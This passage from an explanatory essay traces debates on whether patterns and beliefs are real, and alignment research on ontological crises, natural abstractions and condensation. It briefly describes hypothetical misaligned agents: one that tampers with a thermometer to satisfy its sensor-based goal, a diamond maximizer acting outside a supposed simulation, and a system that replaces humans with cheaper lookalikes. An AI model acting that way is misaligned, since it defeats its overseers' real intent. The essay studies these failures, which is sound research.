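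Wallace concludes that the fluid is a pattern in what the atoms do. It is not simply all the atoms together, because the atoms are separate points in mostly empty space, while the fluid is continuous. He also points out that nobody treats the fluid as a sum of atoms when deriving its equations. In the clearest derivations he knows, physicists identify it with some of the slowest, broadest waves in the distribution of the atoms. He counts the pattern as real because many large-scale features of the box would be impossible in practice to calculate without it.

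Wallace thinks people have beliefs in just this sense. Anyone who says that beliefs are "merely" patterns, and so don't exist, has to say the same of fluids, atoms and electrons, since electrons are patterns in quantum fields, and probably of space and time as well. This is a good argument against treating patterns as less real than other things. But the evidence for beliefs is still weaker than the evidence for fluids. Physicists have derived the fluid equations from the behavior of atoms, whereas Wallace grants that for cognition there are at most suggestive fragments of such a derivation.

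Wallace also acknowledges two problems that his criterion leaves open. If "real" only means "useful to us", then what is real depends on the observer's convenience again. And a scientist who uses the useful patterns without calling them real will do exactly the same science as one who calls them real. Wallace responds by starting from the mathematics. The theory of the atoms approximately contains the theory of the fluid, and this is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on anyone's choice. How to put that fact into words is partly a matter of convenience. For example, someone can treat density as basic and derive mass from it, or the other way round, and the choice makes no difference to fluid dynamics. Wallace extends this to belief only tentatively, because psychologists, unlike physicists, state most of their theories in ordinary language.

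### Ladyman and Ross's definition

James Ladyman and Don Ross wanted a criterion that depended less on convenience. In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007) they kept the requirements that a real pattern be projectible and that it encode some data more efficiently than the bit map. They added that no physically possible device should be able to compute those data from another real pattern that is more efficient still. They aimed to admit all and only the patterns that a complete description of the world needs. This should exclude trout-turkeys, because whatever anyone can predict about them follows from what they know about trout and turkeys.

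Ladyman and Ross used logical depth, a quantity that the physicist Charles Bennett introduced, to measure how much computation a pattern requires. The logical depth of some data is the number of steps a computer needs to produce them from their shortest program. A record of a million coin tosses is shallow, since its shortest program just contains the record and prints it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 are also shallow, because their program is tiny and finishes quickly. A Game of Life grid that started from a few dozen cells and ran for a million ticks may be deep. Its program is also tiny, since it contains only those cells and the rule, but there may be no way to get the result without working through all the ticks.

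Depth therefore measures how much computation a description requires rather than how long it is, and the difference matters for belief. The laws that govern the photons from Dennett's brick fit on a page, but applying them takes an enormous amount of calculation. Folk psychology predicts that she will duck in a step or two. By Ladyman and Ross's definition, the physical account could displace beliefs only if it required less computation, and it requires far more.

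### Patterns with padding

Suñé and Martínez (2021), in *Real patterns and indispensability*, found that the definition lets in patterns it was meant to exclude. They simplified the definition by replacing logical depth with *K*, the length of the shortest program that outputs some data. *K*(*D*|*P*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data *D* when it can use *P* as an input. They say their argument also works for logical depth.

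Suppose three random files, *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃, are 200 megabytes each. Joined end to end, they make *A*, and two copies of *A* make the data *D*, which come to 1,200 megabytes. Because *D* repeats *A*, a program of just over 600 megabytes can produce it. *A* is a pattern in *D*, and so is *A*₁, which a researcher might discover before noticing the rest. Another file, *Q*, combines *A*₁ with 200 megabytes of fresh random noise. The noise has nothing to do with *D*, so *Q* is a wasteful version of *A*₁.

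| Pattern | Its length | Further information needed to produce *D* | Ladyman and Ross | Suñé and Martínez |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 600 MB | Almost none | Real | Real |
| *A*₁ | 200 MB | 400 MB | Real | Real |
| *Q* | 400 MB | 400 MB | Real | Not real |

*Q* passes Ladyman and Ross's test because they disqualify a pattern only if something cheaper yields the whole of *D*, and nothing shorter than 600 megabytes does. Suñé and Martínez instead call *Q* dispensable if there is some other pattern *P* such that

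*K*(*D*|*P*, *Q*) = *K*(*D*|*P*) and *K*(*P*) < *K*(*Q*).

In words, anyone who already has *P* learns nothing more about *D* from *Q*, and *P* is simpler than *Q*. *A*₁ makes *Q* dispensable in this way. On their definition, a real pattern carries information about some dataset and is not dispensable for it.

This criterion still needs Dennett's comparison with the bit map. The first half of a series of a million random coin tosses carries a great deal of information about the whole series, and nothing simpler carries the same information, yet it isn't a pattern. Suñé and Martínez avoid the problem by reserving the word "pattern" for whatever makes data compressible. They also admit that anyone can make a random file count as a real pattern by inventing a "dataset" that contains two copies of it. The definition is only interesting for data that come from actual research, and they leave open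 what counts as such data.

Their definition counts epicycles as dispensable, as it should, because Kepler's laws are simpler and imply everything the ancient tables got right about the planets. It also makes the dispute between Dennett and Churchland fairly precise. A future neuroscience that predicted everything folk psychology predicts, and more, would not by itself eliminate beliefs, because it would almost certainly be more complex. Churchland would need a simpler theory that made the same predictions, and his comparison of folk psychology with alchemy suggests he expected one. Nobody has produced such a theory of human behavior.

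Ella's case is still as Dennett left it. Brown's and Jones's readings each get about fifty things right that the other gets wrong, so neither makes the other dispensable. Mara's case is worse, because the accounts of her goals and lapses may differ only slightly in length, and the choice of programming language can reverse a small difference. It would be strange if what she really wanted depended on that choice.

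### How much interpretation a pattern needs

Engel complained that comparing files with files shows little about how a pattern relates to the physical thing that is supposed to have it. Tyler Millhouse took up this question in "Really Real Patterns" (2021). On his account, a physical system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can translate the system's physical states into a close match for the states that the pattern describes. A research brief from the Santa Fe Institute explains the point in terms of how much an observer has to read into the measurements. It gives the example of neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots of apparent brain activity because they had deliberately left out the usual correction for chance results.

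Millhouse's proposal deals well with a puzzle about what counts as computing. A warm rock passes through a long series of physical states. Someone could pair the first state with the opening position of a famous chess game, the second with the position after white's first move, and so on, and claim that the rock is playing chess. But this pairing has to list every move. At about 4.9 bits a move, a game of eighty moves takes about 390 bits, and a thousand such games take 390,000. Translating Dennett's chess player in the Game of Life requires only a key from gliders to moves, and the same key works for every game the machine plays. It also works for games the machine might have played if its opponent had replied differently, which the rock's list doesn't cover.

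Contrived interpretations fail because their contrived parts have to be built into the translator. This failure is a matter of degree, as it should be, since a translator can be somewhat long without being a complete record of what it is supposed to find.

When applied to belief, Millhouse's test depends more on how the brain works than Dennett wanted. It can distinguish two systems that behave alike for different reasons, which Dennett's criterion cannot do, at least when the data are what someone says and does. If Fodor is right, quite a short translator program might be able to find the sentences in someone's brain and read them off. If the brain works more as Churchland imagined, the translator would have to be longer, though perhaps not hopelessly long. Block's lookup table does badly on the test because its only relevant state is its place in a list of conversations. A translator would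 have to work out what Aunt Bertha would believe at that point, so nearly all the intelligence would be in the translator.

However, a program could contain the laws of physics, simulate Mrs. Gardner being asked what she thinks, and report her answers. It might be fairly short but take longer than the age of the universe to run. Accepting it as a translator comes close to returning to judging beliefs by behavior. A limit on running time, in the spirit of logical depth, would close this loophole but would require specifying the limit.

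### McAllister's case that every pattern is real

McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that the search for a criterion for real patterns cannot succeed. His chapter appears in *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature*, which Penguin describes as the first book devoted to the topic. Millhouse, Stephen Petersen and Ross edited the book, and Wallace and Ladyman also contributed to it.

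McAllister begins with arithmetic. Take any dataset *E* and any pattern *A* of the same length, and let *R* be whatever is left after subtracting one from the other. Then

*E* = *A* + *R*.

This works for every possible pattern, so every dataset contains all of them, each with its own level of noise. Scientists use this constantly. For example, measurements of sea height fit an ellipsoid whose surface is about twenty kilometers farther from the Earth's center at the equator than at the poles, because the Earth spins. Uneven gravity adds hills and valleys, so the sea, measured from that ellipsoid, is some 150 meters higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. Tides, winds, currents and differences in saltiness add smaller patterns, such as a 0.2-meter difference in sea level between the two ends of the Panama Canal.

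If only some patterns correspond to structures in the world, there must be a detectable difference between those and the rest. McAllister requires that any proposed difference neither assume that we already know what the world contains nor depend on our preferences. A rule that real patterns have less than 10% noise would fail because a threshold set by convention can't establish what exists.

He thinks projectibility fails as a test of which patterns are real. Suppose two patterns each have a noise level of *n*% in some data, but in new data one stays at *n*% and the other gets noisier. We have learned something about the noise, he says, but calling only the steady pattern real makes *n* an arbitrary threshold. He adds that if we had all the observations scientists will ever make, the order in which they made them would be irrelevant to what exists.

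McAllister uses an imagined experiment to argue against judging which patterns are real by economy of description. In it, a real cause produces a pattern *P*, which gives the shortest description of the results. The results also contain a bogus pattern, *Q*, that nothing causes. An experimenter could alter the other causes, without changing the cause of *P*, until *Q* gave the shortest description instead. The cause of *P* would be as real as before, but the economy test would wrongly pick out *Q*.

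He concludes that all patterns are real. The world causes the whole of a dataset, so each part of it must have causes, including the part that a given project treats as noise. Astronomers studying starlight used to ignore the dark lines that ozone in the atmosphere left in their records. In 2005, Elizabeth Griffin went back to those records to find out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

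Two-part description length counters much of this, because it includes the bits needed for the pattern as well as for the remainder. If we describe a frame of 900 random dots using another random frame, the second frame takes 900 bits. The two disagree at about half the dots, so the remainder takes about 900 more, which makes the description about twice as long as the bit map. Neat stripes take few bits to specify but still leave a remainder of about 900 bits. Copying the pattern from the frame itself leaves almost no remainder, but the pattern then takes 900 bits. Every pattern is "in" the frame in McAllister's sense, but none makes the description shorter than the bit map.

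This also supplies a threshold that nobody chose. Suppose the stripes in Dennett's frame E, which has 33% noise, continue into a new frame with 40%. By McAllister's account of projectibility, the stripes have failed to project because the noise increased. But someone who already knows about them can still describe the new frame in about 874 bits, 26 fewer than the bit map, and can still make money betting on the dots. At 50% noise, knowing about the stripes helps with neither. The mathematics of prediction sets this threshold, as Dennett's phrase "better than chance" implies. The order of discovery doesn't matter, since one can take all the observations at once and ask whether a pattern that fits one part of them also shortens the description of the rest.

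McAllister's positive argument also has a gap, because explaining a total doesn't show that each part of it has its own cause. A $10 lunch bill equals $1,000 minus $990, but it doesn't follow that anything on the table cost $1,000. Likewise, an oceanographer could add a kilometer-high portrait of Napoleon to the map of the sea surface, as long as the remainder subtracted it. The causes of the sea's height explain the total, but they give no reason to think that anything in the ocean produced the portrait.

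His argument about the rearranged experiment is stronger, although an experimenter who arranges things so that *Q* fits has given *Q* a cause, so *Q* is no longer bogus in the new data. He is right that what compresses best depends on the data, and that a real cause can go undetected. Stripes under 49% noise would save about a quarter of a bit in a frame of 900 dots, far less than it takes to describe them. Over a thousand such frames they would save about 260 bits, which is more than enough. So failing Dennett's test on one dataset is weak evidence that the data contain no real pattern. And the sea contains many patterns at different scales, so nobody should expect a criterion to leave just one.

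McAllister accuses Ladyman and Ross of expecting that. The charge seems too strong, since *A* and *A*₁ both pass the version of their test that Suñé and Martínez examined. His objection to the words "physically possible" is stronger. Nobody can know which devices or perspectives are physically possible without relying on current physics, so the definition can't be used to work out what exists from raw data alone. But Ladyman and Ross start from the sciences and ask how the things that different sciences describe fit together, and they never wanted to work from raw data alone.

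### Independent measurements

Ladyman (2026), in *Patterns All The Way Up*, thinks that the Game of Life has been useful but has misled people about real patterns. The game has a bottom level, the cells, which fixes everything else. Physics has no such level so far, since the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity are separate, incomplete theories. The game's cells also don't really act on one another, because the computer running the game makes all the changes. A living thing, by contrast, has to use actual physical and chemical mechanisms to stay alive.

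Some of this supports the view that beliefs are real. If there is no bottom level, beliefs can't be less real for not belonging to it. Ladyman holds that what exists depends on scale throughout science. There is no chemistry at temperatures where atomic nuclei can't hold on to electrons, and the number of tectonic plates depends on how exactly geologists define a plate, though everyone agrees on the major ones. Some vagueness about how many beliefs a person has is then no reason to doubt that beliefs are real.

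His other, more demanding warning is that a glider can be found only by looking at the cells, whereas the things scientists believe in show up in several kinds of data. Ladyman calls this triangulation. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré accepted atoms after Jean Perrin and others had counted them by entirely different methods and got matching numbers. Geologists first proposed moving plates to explain rocks and fossils, and the idea won general acceptance when magnetic measurements of the ocean floor agreed with it. McAllister mentions agreement across datasets as another possible criterion, but has argued against it elsewhere. Triangulation would also rule out the salmon's apparent brain activity, which no other instrument would have found.

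Ladyman says that people and social structures have as good a claim to exist as cells and galaxies, insofar as they triangulate. He doesn't work through the case of belief. If Mrs. Gardner believes that the boss is coming, she will say so, lay an extra place and keep looking at the clock. These are different kinds of evidence, but a critic can object that they are all behavior and that folk psychology connects them. Bodily measurements are more independent. In a concealed-information test, an examiner shows a suspect pictures of several weapons and records tiny changes in sweating, which tend to be larger for the weapon the suspect recognizes from the crime. The result can contradict what the suspect says. But the test establishes only that the suspect recognizes a knife, and leaves open most of what they believe about it. Psychologists' measurements of belief don't agree nearly as well as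 physicists' measurements of the number of atoms, so beliefs seem to meet Ladyman's criterion in outline more than in detail.

Persons pass the test easily, because a face, a voice, fingerprints and a medical history all identify the same individual. The self as the main character in someone's own story does worse than Sebo's broader version, because a man's bank statements can contradict his claim to be generous. The idea of a single controller inside the head does worst, given Gazzaniga's experiments.

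Tom's words, what he gives up and how he feels when he lets someone down all indicate that he values keeping promises. We may be able to triangulate what was good for Lonnie even better, since a blood test for dehydration, his recovery after the 7-Up and his later preferences would all support the same conclusion. Railton's broader claim about moral rightness has less support of this kind, because societies become restless for many reasons besides the neglect of somebody's interests. Mara's goals remain the hardest to triangulate, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already takes all her behavior into account, so we would need to measure something other than her behavior.

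## 2011–2026: whether a machine's concepts can be translated into ours

Even if persons and their beliefs are real patterns, someone who wants a machine to look after people still has to find whatever stands for people in the machine's model of the world. That model may look nothing like common sense, and it may change as the machine learns.

### A goal written in an outdated ontology

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent whose goal depends on an ontology, or picture of the world, that the agent later gives up. Programmers can write a goal by hand only in terms they understand, so they might start the agent with a simple ontology and a utility function, which assigns each state in that ontology a number for how good it is. But a capable agent will revise its ontology, and the old utility function may no longer apply to anything.

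De Blanc describes an agent trained in classical physics that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new ontology may not include atoms, in which case it can no longer tell which states have the right temperature. He called this an ontological crisis. Programmers could avoid it by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which mean the same to the agent whatever it thinks causes them. But people want the room to be warm, and an agent that cares only about the reading may tamper with the thermometer.

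He proposed translating each state in the new ontology into the old one and applying the old utility function to the result. If *U* is the old function and *φ* is the translation, a new state *s* gets the value *U*(*φ*(*s*)). When *φ* gives several old states with different probabilities, the agent averages their utilities, weighted by probability. To find *φ*, he ignored the names of the states and compared the two models' predictions. With a good translation, each model can be used to predict the effects of actions in the other, and both models predict the same sensor readings.

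De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns the corridor has five positions. The best translation from ten runs of a simple search program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and divided the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle positions. The agent therefore still goes to the right-hand end, which is what most people would want. De Blanc admitted that the method was ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. The corridor is also an easy case, because the old model was nearly right.

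In *Diamond maximizer*, published on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to build an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. Diamond is carbon in which each atom bonds to four other carbon atoms, a much clearer definition than we have for the things people value. Another Arbital article, *Ontology identification problem*, explains how even this goal could go wrong.

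In one thought experiment, programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They let a machine consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, and tell it to make more diamond, measured by counting carbon atoms bonded to four others. Experiments then give results that ordinary arrangements of such atoms can't explain. Because the machine can't conclude that atoms have parts, its simplest remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear and quantum physics and controlling what the machine sees. It will then try to make more diamond outside the supposed simulation, and nobody can predict what it would do to our world.

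A sensible person would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and would keep making diamonds. According to Arbital, nobody had a formula for this step, and it can involve a choice. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, and the old definition doesn't settle whether it counts. People face a similar problem in deciding whether chimpanzees are persons, having learned to care about whole human minds before they knew what parts a mind has. A real machine would probably face such choices long before it discovered any new physics, because it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

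### Rescuing the goal

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky advises that whatever a valued thing turns out to consist of should, by default, take over its role in our values. For example, people who value warmth for its own sake might learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because there is "really" no heat, but Yudkowsky recommends that they conclude this motion is what heat always was, and value it as they valued warmth before. If they had also valued the "heat" of chili peppers, they would have to decide whether that still counted.

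People who despair when they hear that there is no heat are eliminativists about warmth. Yudkowsky thought people who feel that a universe of atoms leaves no room for love, or even persons, are in much the same position as the diamond machine. Dennett's argument helps here, because an old concept can be rescued only if it tracked a real pattern.

But Yudkowsky was recommending what an agent should do, not predicting what it would do. He pointed out that an agent that stopped valuing warmth would be just as consistent as one that came to value moving particles. Rescuing a value also requires the new ontology to contain the pattern in some form the machine can find.

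### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed that a machine's concepts can usually be translated into ours. His natural abstraction hypothesis, as Alfred Harwood (2024) summarizes it in *Abstractions are not Natural*, is that some abstractions are natural, meaning that a wide variety of minds should end up using them. An abstraction here is a fairly small summary that keeps the information relevant to prediction.

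Dennett had argued that such summaries can describe real patterns, which different creatures might or might not notice. Wentworth adds that sufficiently capable minds will tend to notice the same ones. Some participants in online discussions of the hypothesis have connected it to Dennett's work and debated whether an agent is just anything toward which it is useful to take the intentional stance. Wentworth and his coauthor David Lorell cite Quine but not Dennett in their main formal paper.

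Quine's problem was that two models can make exactly the same predictions and have completely different internal structures. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when someone can be sure that her concept can be worked out from another person's concepts, whatever those are.

### The theorem about natural latents

Alice and Bob each have a model of two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as two separate portions of the gas in a container. They make the same predictions about these parts:

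*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Alice's model) = *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Bob's model).

They each posit a latent variable, possibly a different one, to explain how the two parts are related. They may disagree about everything else.

The first is mediation. A latent Λ mediates between the parts if they are independent of each other once its value is known:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).

Temperature is a mediator for a gas at equilibrium, because someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about the molecules in one part of the gas by examining a distant part. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's latents are both mediators.

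The second is redundancy. A latent is redundant if each part is enough to determine it, so that there are two functions with

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

Temperature also very nearly passes this test, because a thermometer in either portion gives the same reading. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

The central theorem is that any mediator determines anything redundant. The proof is short when both conditions hold exactly. Let *M* be a mediator and *R* something redundant. Once the value of *M* is fixed, the two parts are independent, so the value of *R* computed from the first part is independent of the value computed from the second. But these two values are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has just one possible value. Fixing *M* therefore fixes *R*, so *R* is a function of *M*.

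If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent is a mediator, so hers is a function of his. For example, if she thinks in terms of temperature and he uses the average energy of a molecule, or something much stranger, the temperature can still be worked out from what he uses.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice has this guarantee only if her latent is natural. Bob could use the first part, *X*₁, as his latent, because once he knows *X*₁ he can learn nothing more about it from the second part, *X*₂. He could also use *X*₂. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice's latent must be a function of *X*₁ alone and also of *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. It also follows that if Alice and Bob both use natural latents for the same two parts, each latent determines the other.

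The theorem is about what can be worked out from Bob's latent, whether or not Bob works it out. If he uses *X*₁, he keeps a record of every molecule in one portion of gas. The record determines the temperature, but Bob may never calculate it. Nozick's Martians, who track the particles in a stockbroker's office, are in the same position, so the theorem doesn't show that they would have our concepts.

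Wentworth and Lorell argue separately, and less formally, that many minds would use natural latents. Every mediator contains at least the information in a natural latent, so the natural latent is the least information a mind can carry from one prediction to the next without losing anything relevant. A mind with limited capacity would therefore benefit from using it. This argument is plausible for minds with tight limits, but much less so for Nozick's Martians, whom he imagined with arbitrarily large capacity.

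### Two batches of coin flips

Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so the theorem would be of little use if small errors ruined it. Wentworth and Lorell work out an example in which Carol has a biased coin and thinks every possible bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias is a perfect mediator, since the two batches are independent once it is known. The majority side is nearly redundant, because it is usually the same in both batches. It is likely to differ only when the coin is close to fair. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the first, compared with a full bit before seeing any flips.

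This figure is easy to check. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in real doubt only if the bias lies between about 0.47 and 0.53. Carol gave that range a 6% chance. Her uncertainty within it is close to one bit, so her average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits.

In the approximate version of the theorem, the errors add up. The uncertainty about the redundant quantity, given the mediator, is at most

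(mediation error) + 2 × (redundancy error) = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

So anyone who knows the bias can nearly always say which side came up more often. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately halves the bound, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly.

The translation goes in only one direction. We can't tell from a majority of heads whether the bias was 0.6 or 0.9, so the majority doesn't mediate between the batches.

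### Where the guarantee runs out

Wentworth and Lorell stress that natural latents don't always exist. For an exact one, the two parts must always agree about some quantity and otherwise be unrelated. Suppose two towns each have rain on half of all days, and their weather matches nine days out of ten. Every combination of wet and dry sometimes occurs, so there is no informative quantity on which the two towns always agree. Alice could use the first town's weather as her latent and Bob the second's. Both are perfect mediators, and the two models make identical predictions, yet Bob's latent leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

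Another reason the theorem doesn't apply to Brown and Jones is that they make different predictions about Ella. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about the two parts in question, so Brown and Jones might still have translatable concepts for the behavior they both predict in the same way, which doesn't include whether she meant to die.

The five explanations of Mara's lunches do make identical predictions. But no amount of her behavior determines her goal, so the goal is not redundant across any two parts of that behavior. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that another mind's model of her would reveal her goal.

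Belief is a more promising case. Suppose Priya believes either that the last bus leaves at eleven or that it leaves at midnight, and an observer initially thinks these equally likely. Let *X*₁ be what she does on Monday and *X*₂ what she does on Tuesday. Mediation isn't much of a problem, because Bob's latent can include everything else her two days have in common, such as her job and her health, and by the theorem it still determines anything redundant.

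Redundancy fails, however. If Priya goes out only one evening in five, and her belief affects her behavior only on those days, then observing a single day reduces an observer's uncertainty from one bit to 0.8 bits on average. Over thirty days the average uncertainty falls to 0.8³⁰, or about 0.001 bits, so her belief is very nearly redundant across two successive months, provided that she doesn't change her mind. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations in this way.

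Other beliefs are harder to infer from behavior. Kai's belief that garden snails are hermaphrodites might affect his behavior only once every several years. And since a belief affects behavior only in combination with desires and other beliefs, an observer may be able to infer the combination but still be unsure which individual beliefs and desires it contains.

No one has derived such concepts from the physics of even a very simple organism. The bacterium *E. coli* swims toward sugar, and we naturally say that it wants the sugar and detects where the sugar is. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth said that biologists model the cell as a simple dynamical system with some feedback loops, and cannot derive goals or a model of the world from that.

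### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) is a more general attempt to say when two minds will divide up the world the same way. Abram Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it by imagining an information desk where visitors may ask several questions at once. The answers are in notebooks, and each notebook has tags for the questions it helps answer. A clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and the aim is to fetch as few pages as possible.

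Suppose fluid mechanics and population dynamics each take ten pages to explain, and both depend on the same five pages about differential equations.

| Arrangement | Pages fetched for one subject | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 25 | 25 |
| Two notebooks, each with its own copy of the equations | 15 | 30 |
| Two notebooks, with the equations in a third | 15 | 25 |

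The third arrangement is never worse than the others, and it makes differential equations a separate subject. Dennett's criterion gives no reason to prefer it to the single notebook, because both contain 25 pages. We can tell from total length that data contain a pattern, but not how to divide the pattern into concepts. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski says that compression mashes information together, whereas condensation sorts it into droplets, so that a small part is enough to answer a typical question.

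Eisenstat proved that if two people each organize the same data nearly as well as possible, their concepts will approximately correspond. Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, describes this roughly as the claim that there is a right answer to what the concepts in some data are. According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective and wants a theory of what different minds have in common. However, Eisenstat's own mathematics also gives conditions under which one set of concepts is correct.

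Demski also lists serious limitations. Good condensations don't always exist, even approximately. The rule that clerks must fetch every notebook with a matching tag is hard to justify except by the theorems it leads to. The theory also accounts for the effort of fetching information but not the effort of computing with it. This is a particular problem for applying the theory to beliefs, since much of the case for folk psychology is that it lets us predict people's behavior with little calculation.

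*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that any natural latent can be turned into a condensation, and that Wentworth and Lorell's result about two natural latents determining each other is a special case of Eisenstat's. Conversely, a good condensation yields a "weak" natural latent for any group of observations. A weak natural latent must be recoverable when any one observation is left out, but not necessarily from each observation alone. Priya's belief about the bus easily meets this condition over a month, because any 29 days reveal it about as well as all 30. When the conditions hold exactly, a mediator still determines anything that is redundant in this weaker sense, so the belief could be worked out from any latent that explains what her days have in common.

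*Research directions in condensation*, a survey of open problems, casts doubt on a one-to-one match between concepts, which would require the concepts to be well separated. A model of a visual scene might have one variable for the overall shape of a tree and others for its branches. If a branch is nearly as big as the tree, two models can reasonably divide the information between these variables in different ways. Each variable in one model may then correspond to a small group of variables in the other.

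This seems likely to happen with beliefs. Hanako's belief that John drives a Toyota depends on many other beliefs about who John is, and another mind might divide up the same information differently. People could still translate between the two minds, but no single item in the other mind would match Hanako's belief. The survey also says the theory needs more realistic examples, since the main one so far uses sums of dice rolls.

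*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proves a result about language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text. It assumes that hidden concepts generated the text. If the text leaves almost no doubt about those concepts, and the possible next words are varied enough, then the numbers inside the model are a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the individual concepts. The first condition resembles redundancy, since the text has to nearly determine the hidden concepts. But the theorem assumes that there is a true set of concepts, which Quine would have questioned.

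*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves a limit on how often systems trained in two different ways can agree. On tests where two systems either match exactly or don't, the chance that one system of each kind will match is at most the geometric mean of the chances for two of the same kind. For example, if two systems trained the first way match 64% of the time and two trained the second way match 81% of the time, a mixed pair can match at most √(0.64 × 0.81) = 72% of the time. So a mismatch between two kinds of mind may be partly due to differences among minds of the same kind.

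### Whether natural abstractions depend on the observer

Harwood thinks that when minds share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the minds are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue. A system with unlimited memory may not need general concepts, because it can store a separate response for every situation. Goals matter too. He imagines two programs that can change the colors of pixels on a six-by-six board. One earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, while the other earns them for a white border around a black square. Each would form the categories its own scoring rule uses and have no use for the other's. He argues that the hypothesis has very little content if it applies only to systems with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals.

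In a reply, Wentworth accepted that the surroundings have to be similar, but not the rest. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts once people were capable enough to detect them in other ways. He said that if capable, general-purpose systems with different goals or constraints did not converge, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. He added that a system could do without natural abstractions by simulating everything at the quantum level, but this would take exponentially more computation.

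Harwood's board is a good counterexample to the claim that every set of categories comes from the world, but it is unusual in a way that favors him, because its pixels start out in random colors. No pixel gives any information about the others, so there is nothing for a natural latent to capture. In a gas, by contrast, even someone who cares only about where one molecule will be in an hour can't do better than use the temperature, pressure and volume, because collisions soon wipe out the effect of anything else they could realistically measure. A commenter on Harwood's post added that if both programs played on the same board, each would need the other's categories to predict what the other would do.

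Another objection is that there are too many natural abstractions. For any two parts of the world, all the natural latents are equivalent, but there are countless ways to choose the parts. "Human values" might refer to what people's purchases have in common, or the things they praise, or what they would want after long reflection. In *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* (2022), a writer called DragonGod replied that naturalness comes in degrees and that AI systems will mostly use the most natural concepts. But DragonGod also guessed that the most natural concept in this area would be something like the minimum shared by different versions of the values we would be happy for a powerful system to pursue, rather than those values themselves. As a commenter objected, that looks like the original problem again. DragonGod thought it would be safe for a machine to pursue the shared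 minimum, but gave no argument for this.

Some critics also point out that physics doesn't form a single hierarchy in which each level follows neatly from the one below. Physicists use different ontologies at different scales, and even the definition of temperature in terms of molecules depends on which details someone decides to ignore. Ladyman's point that physics has no known bottom level is consistent with this. The theorem about natural latents can still hold, because it needs only two parts of the world and two agents who make the same predictions about them. But any agreement it guarantees covers only those parts. A machine that dealt with the world at a very different scale might make no predictions about the things our concepts describe, and then the theorem would not apply to it.

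### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth suggested that most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about the dangers of AI came from their different views of the natural abstraction hypothesis. On his reading, Yudkowsky expects powerful AI systems to have concepts so alien that nobody could reliably translate "human" or "harm" into them. Wentworth wrote that if this were true, a 99% chance of disaster would seem reasonable to him. A system with the goal of keeping humans around would preserve whatever fit its own concept of "humans", and might replace us with something that fit equally well but needed fewer resources. Wentworth put the chance that Yudkowsky was basically right about this at perhaps 10–20%.

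Yudkowsky's reply was less extreme than the view Wentworth had attributed to him. He wouldn't be surprised if an AI system had a distinct concept of an electron. He expected less overlap with human concepts about action, and much less with what he called reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example was the concept "easy to understand", which a machine with nothing like mental effort might lack, although he thought it might be general enough to have a counterpart. He considered human values heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it.

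This distinction is useful because the best examples of natural latents, such as temperature, don't depend on who is measuring them. But it doesn't show that a machine couldn't represent human values. What Priya finds easy to understand depends on Priya's mind, which is just another part of the world for the machine to model. A commenter made this argument about values, saying that a system that has to predict people will need to represent what they care about. The commenter added that there is little reason to expect the system's own goals to be related to those people's goals.

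Yudkowsky guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether current training methods could reliably make a system pursue any goal its builders intended, even if the system had a suitable concept of that goal. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed much about this, because he didn't expect such training to work either.

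## 2022–2026: attributing beliefs to language models

Engineers who study language models are in much the same position as Nozick's Martians. A language model turns a text into lists of numbers and uses many layers of arithmetic to compute a probability for each word (or piece of a word) that might come next. Training sets the numbers called weights that this arithmetic uses, while the intermediate results, called activations, also depend on the text. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every weight and activation, change any of them, and rerun the model from exactly the same state.

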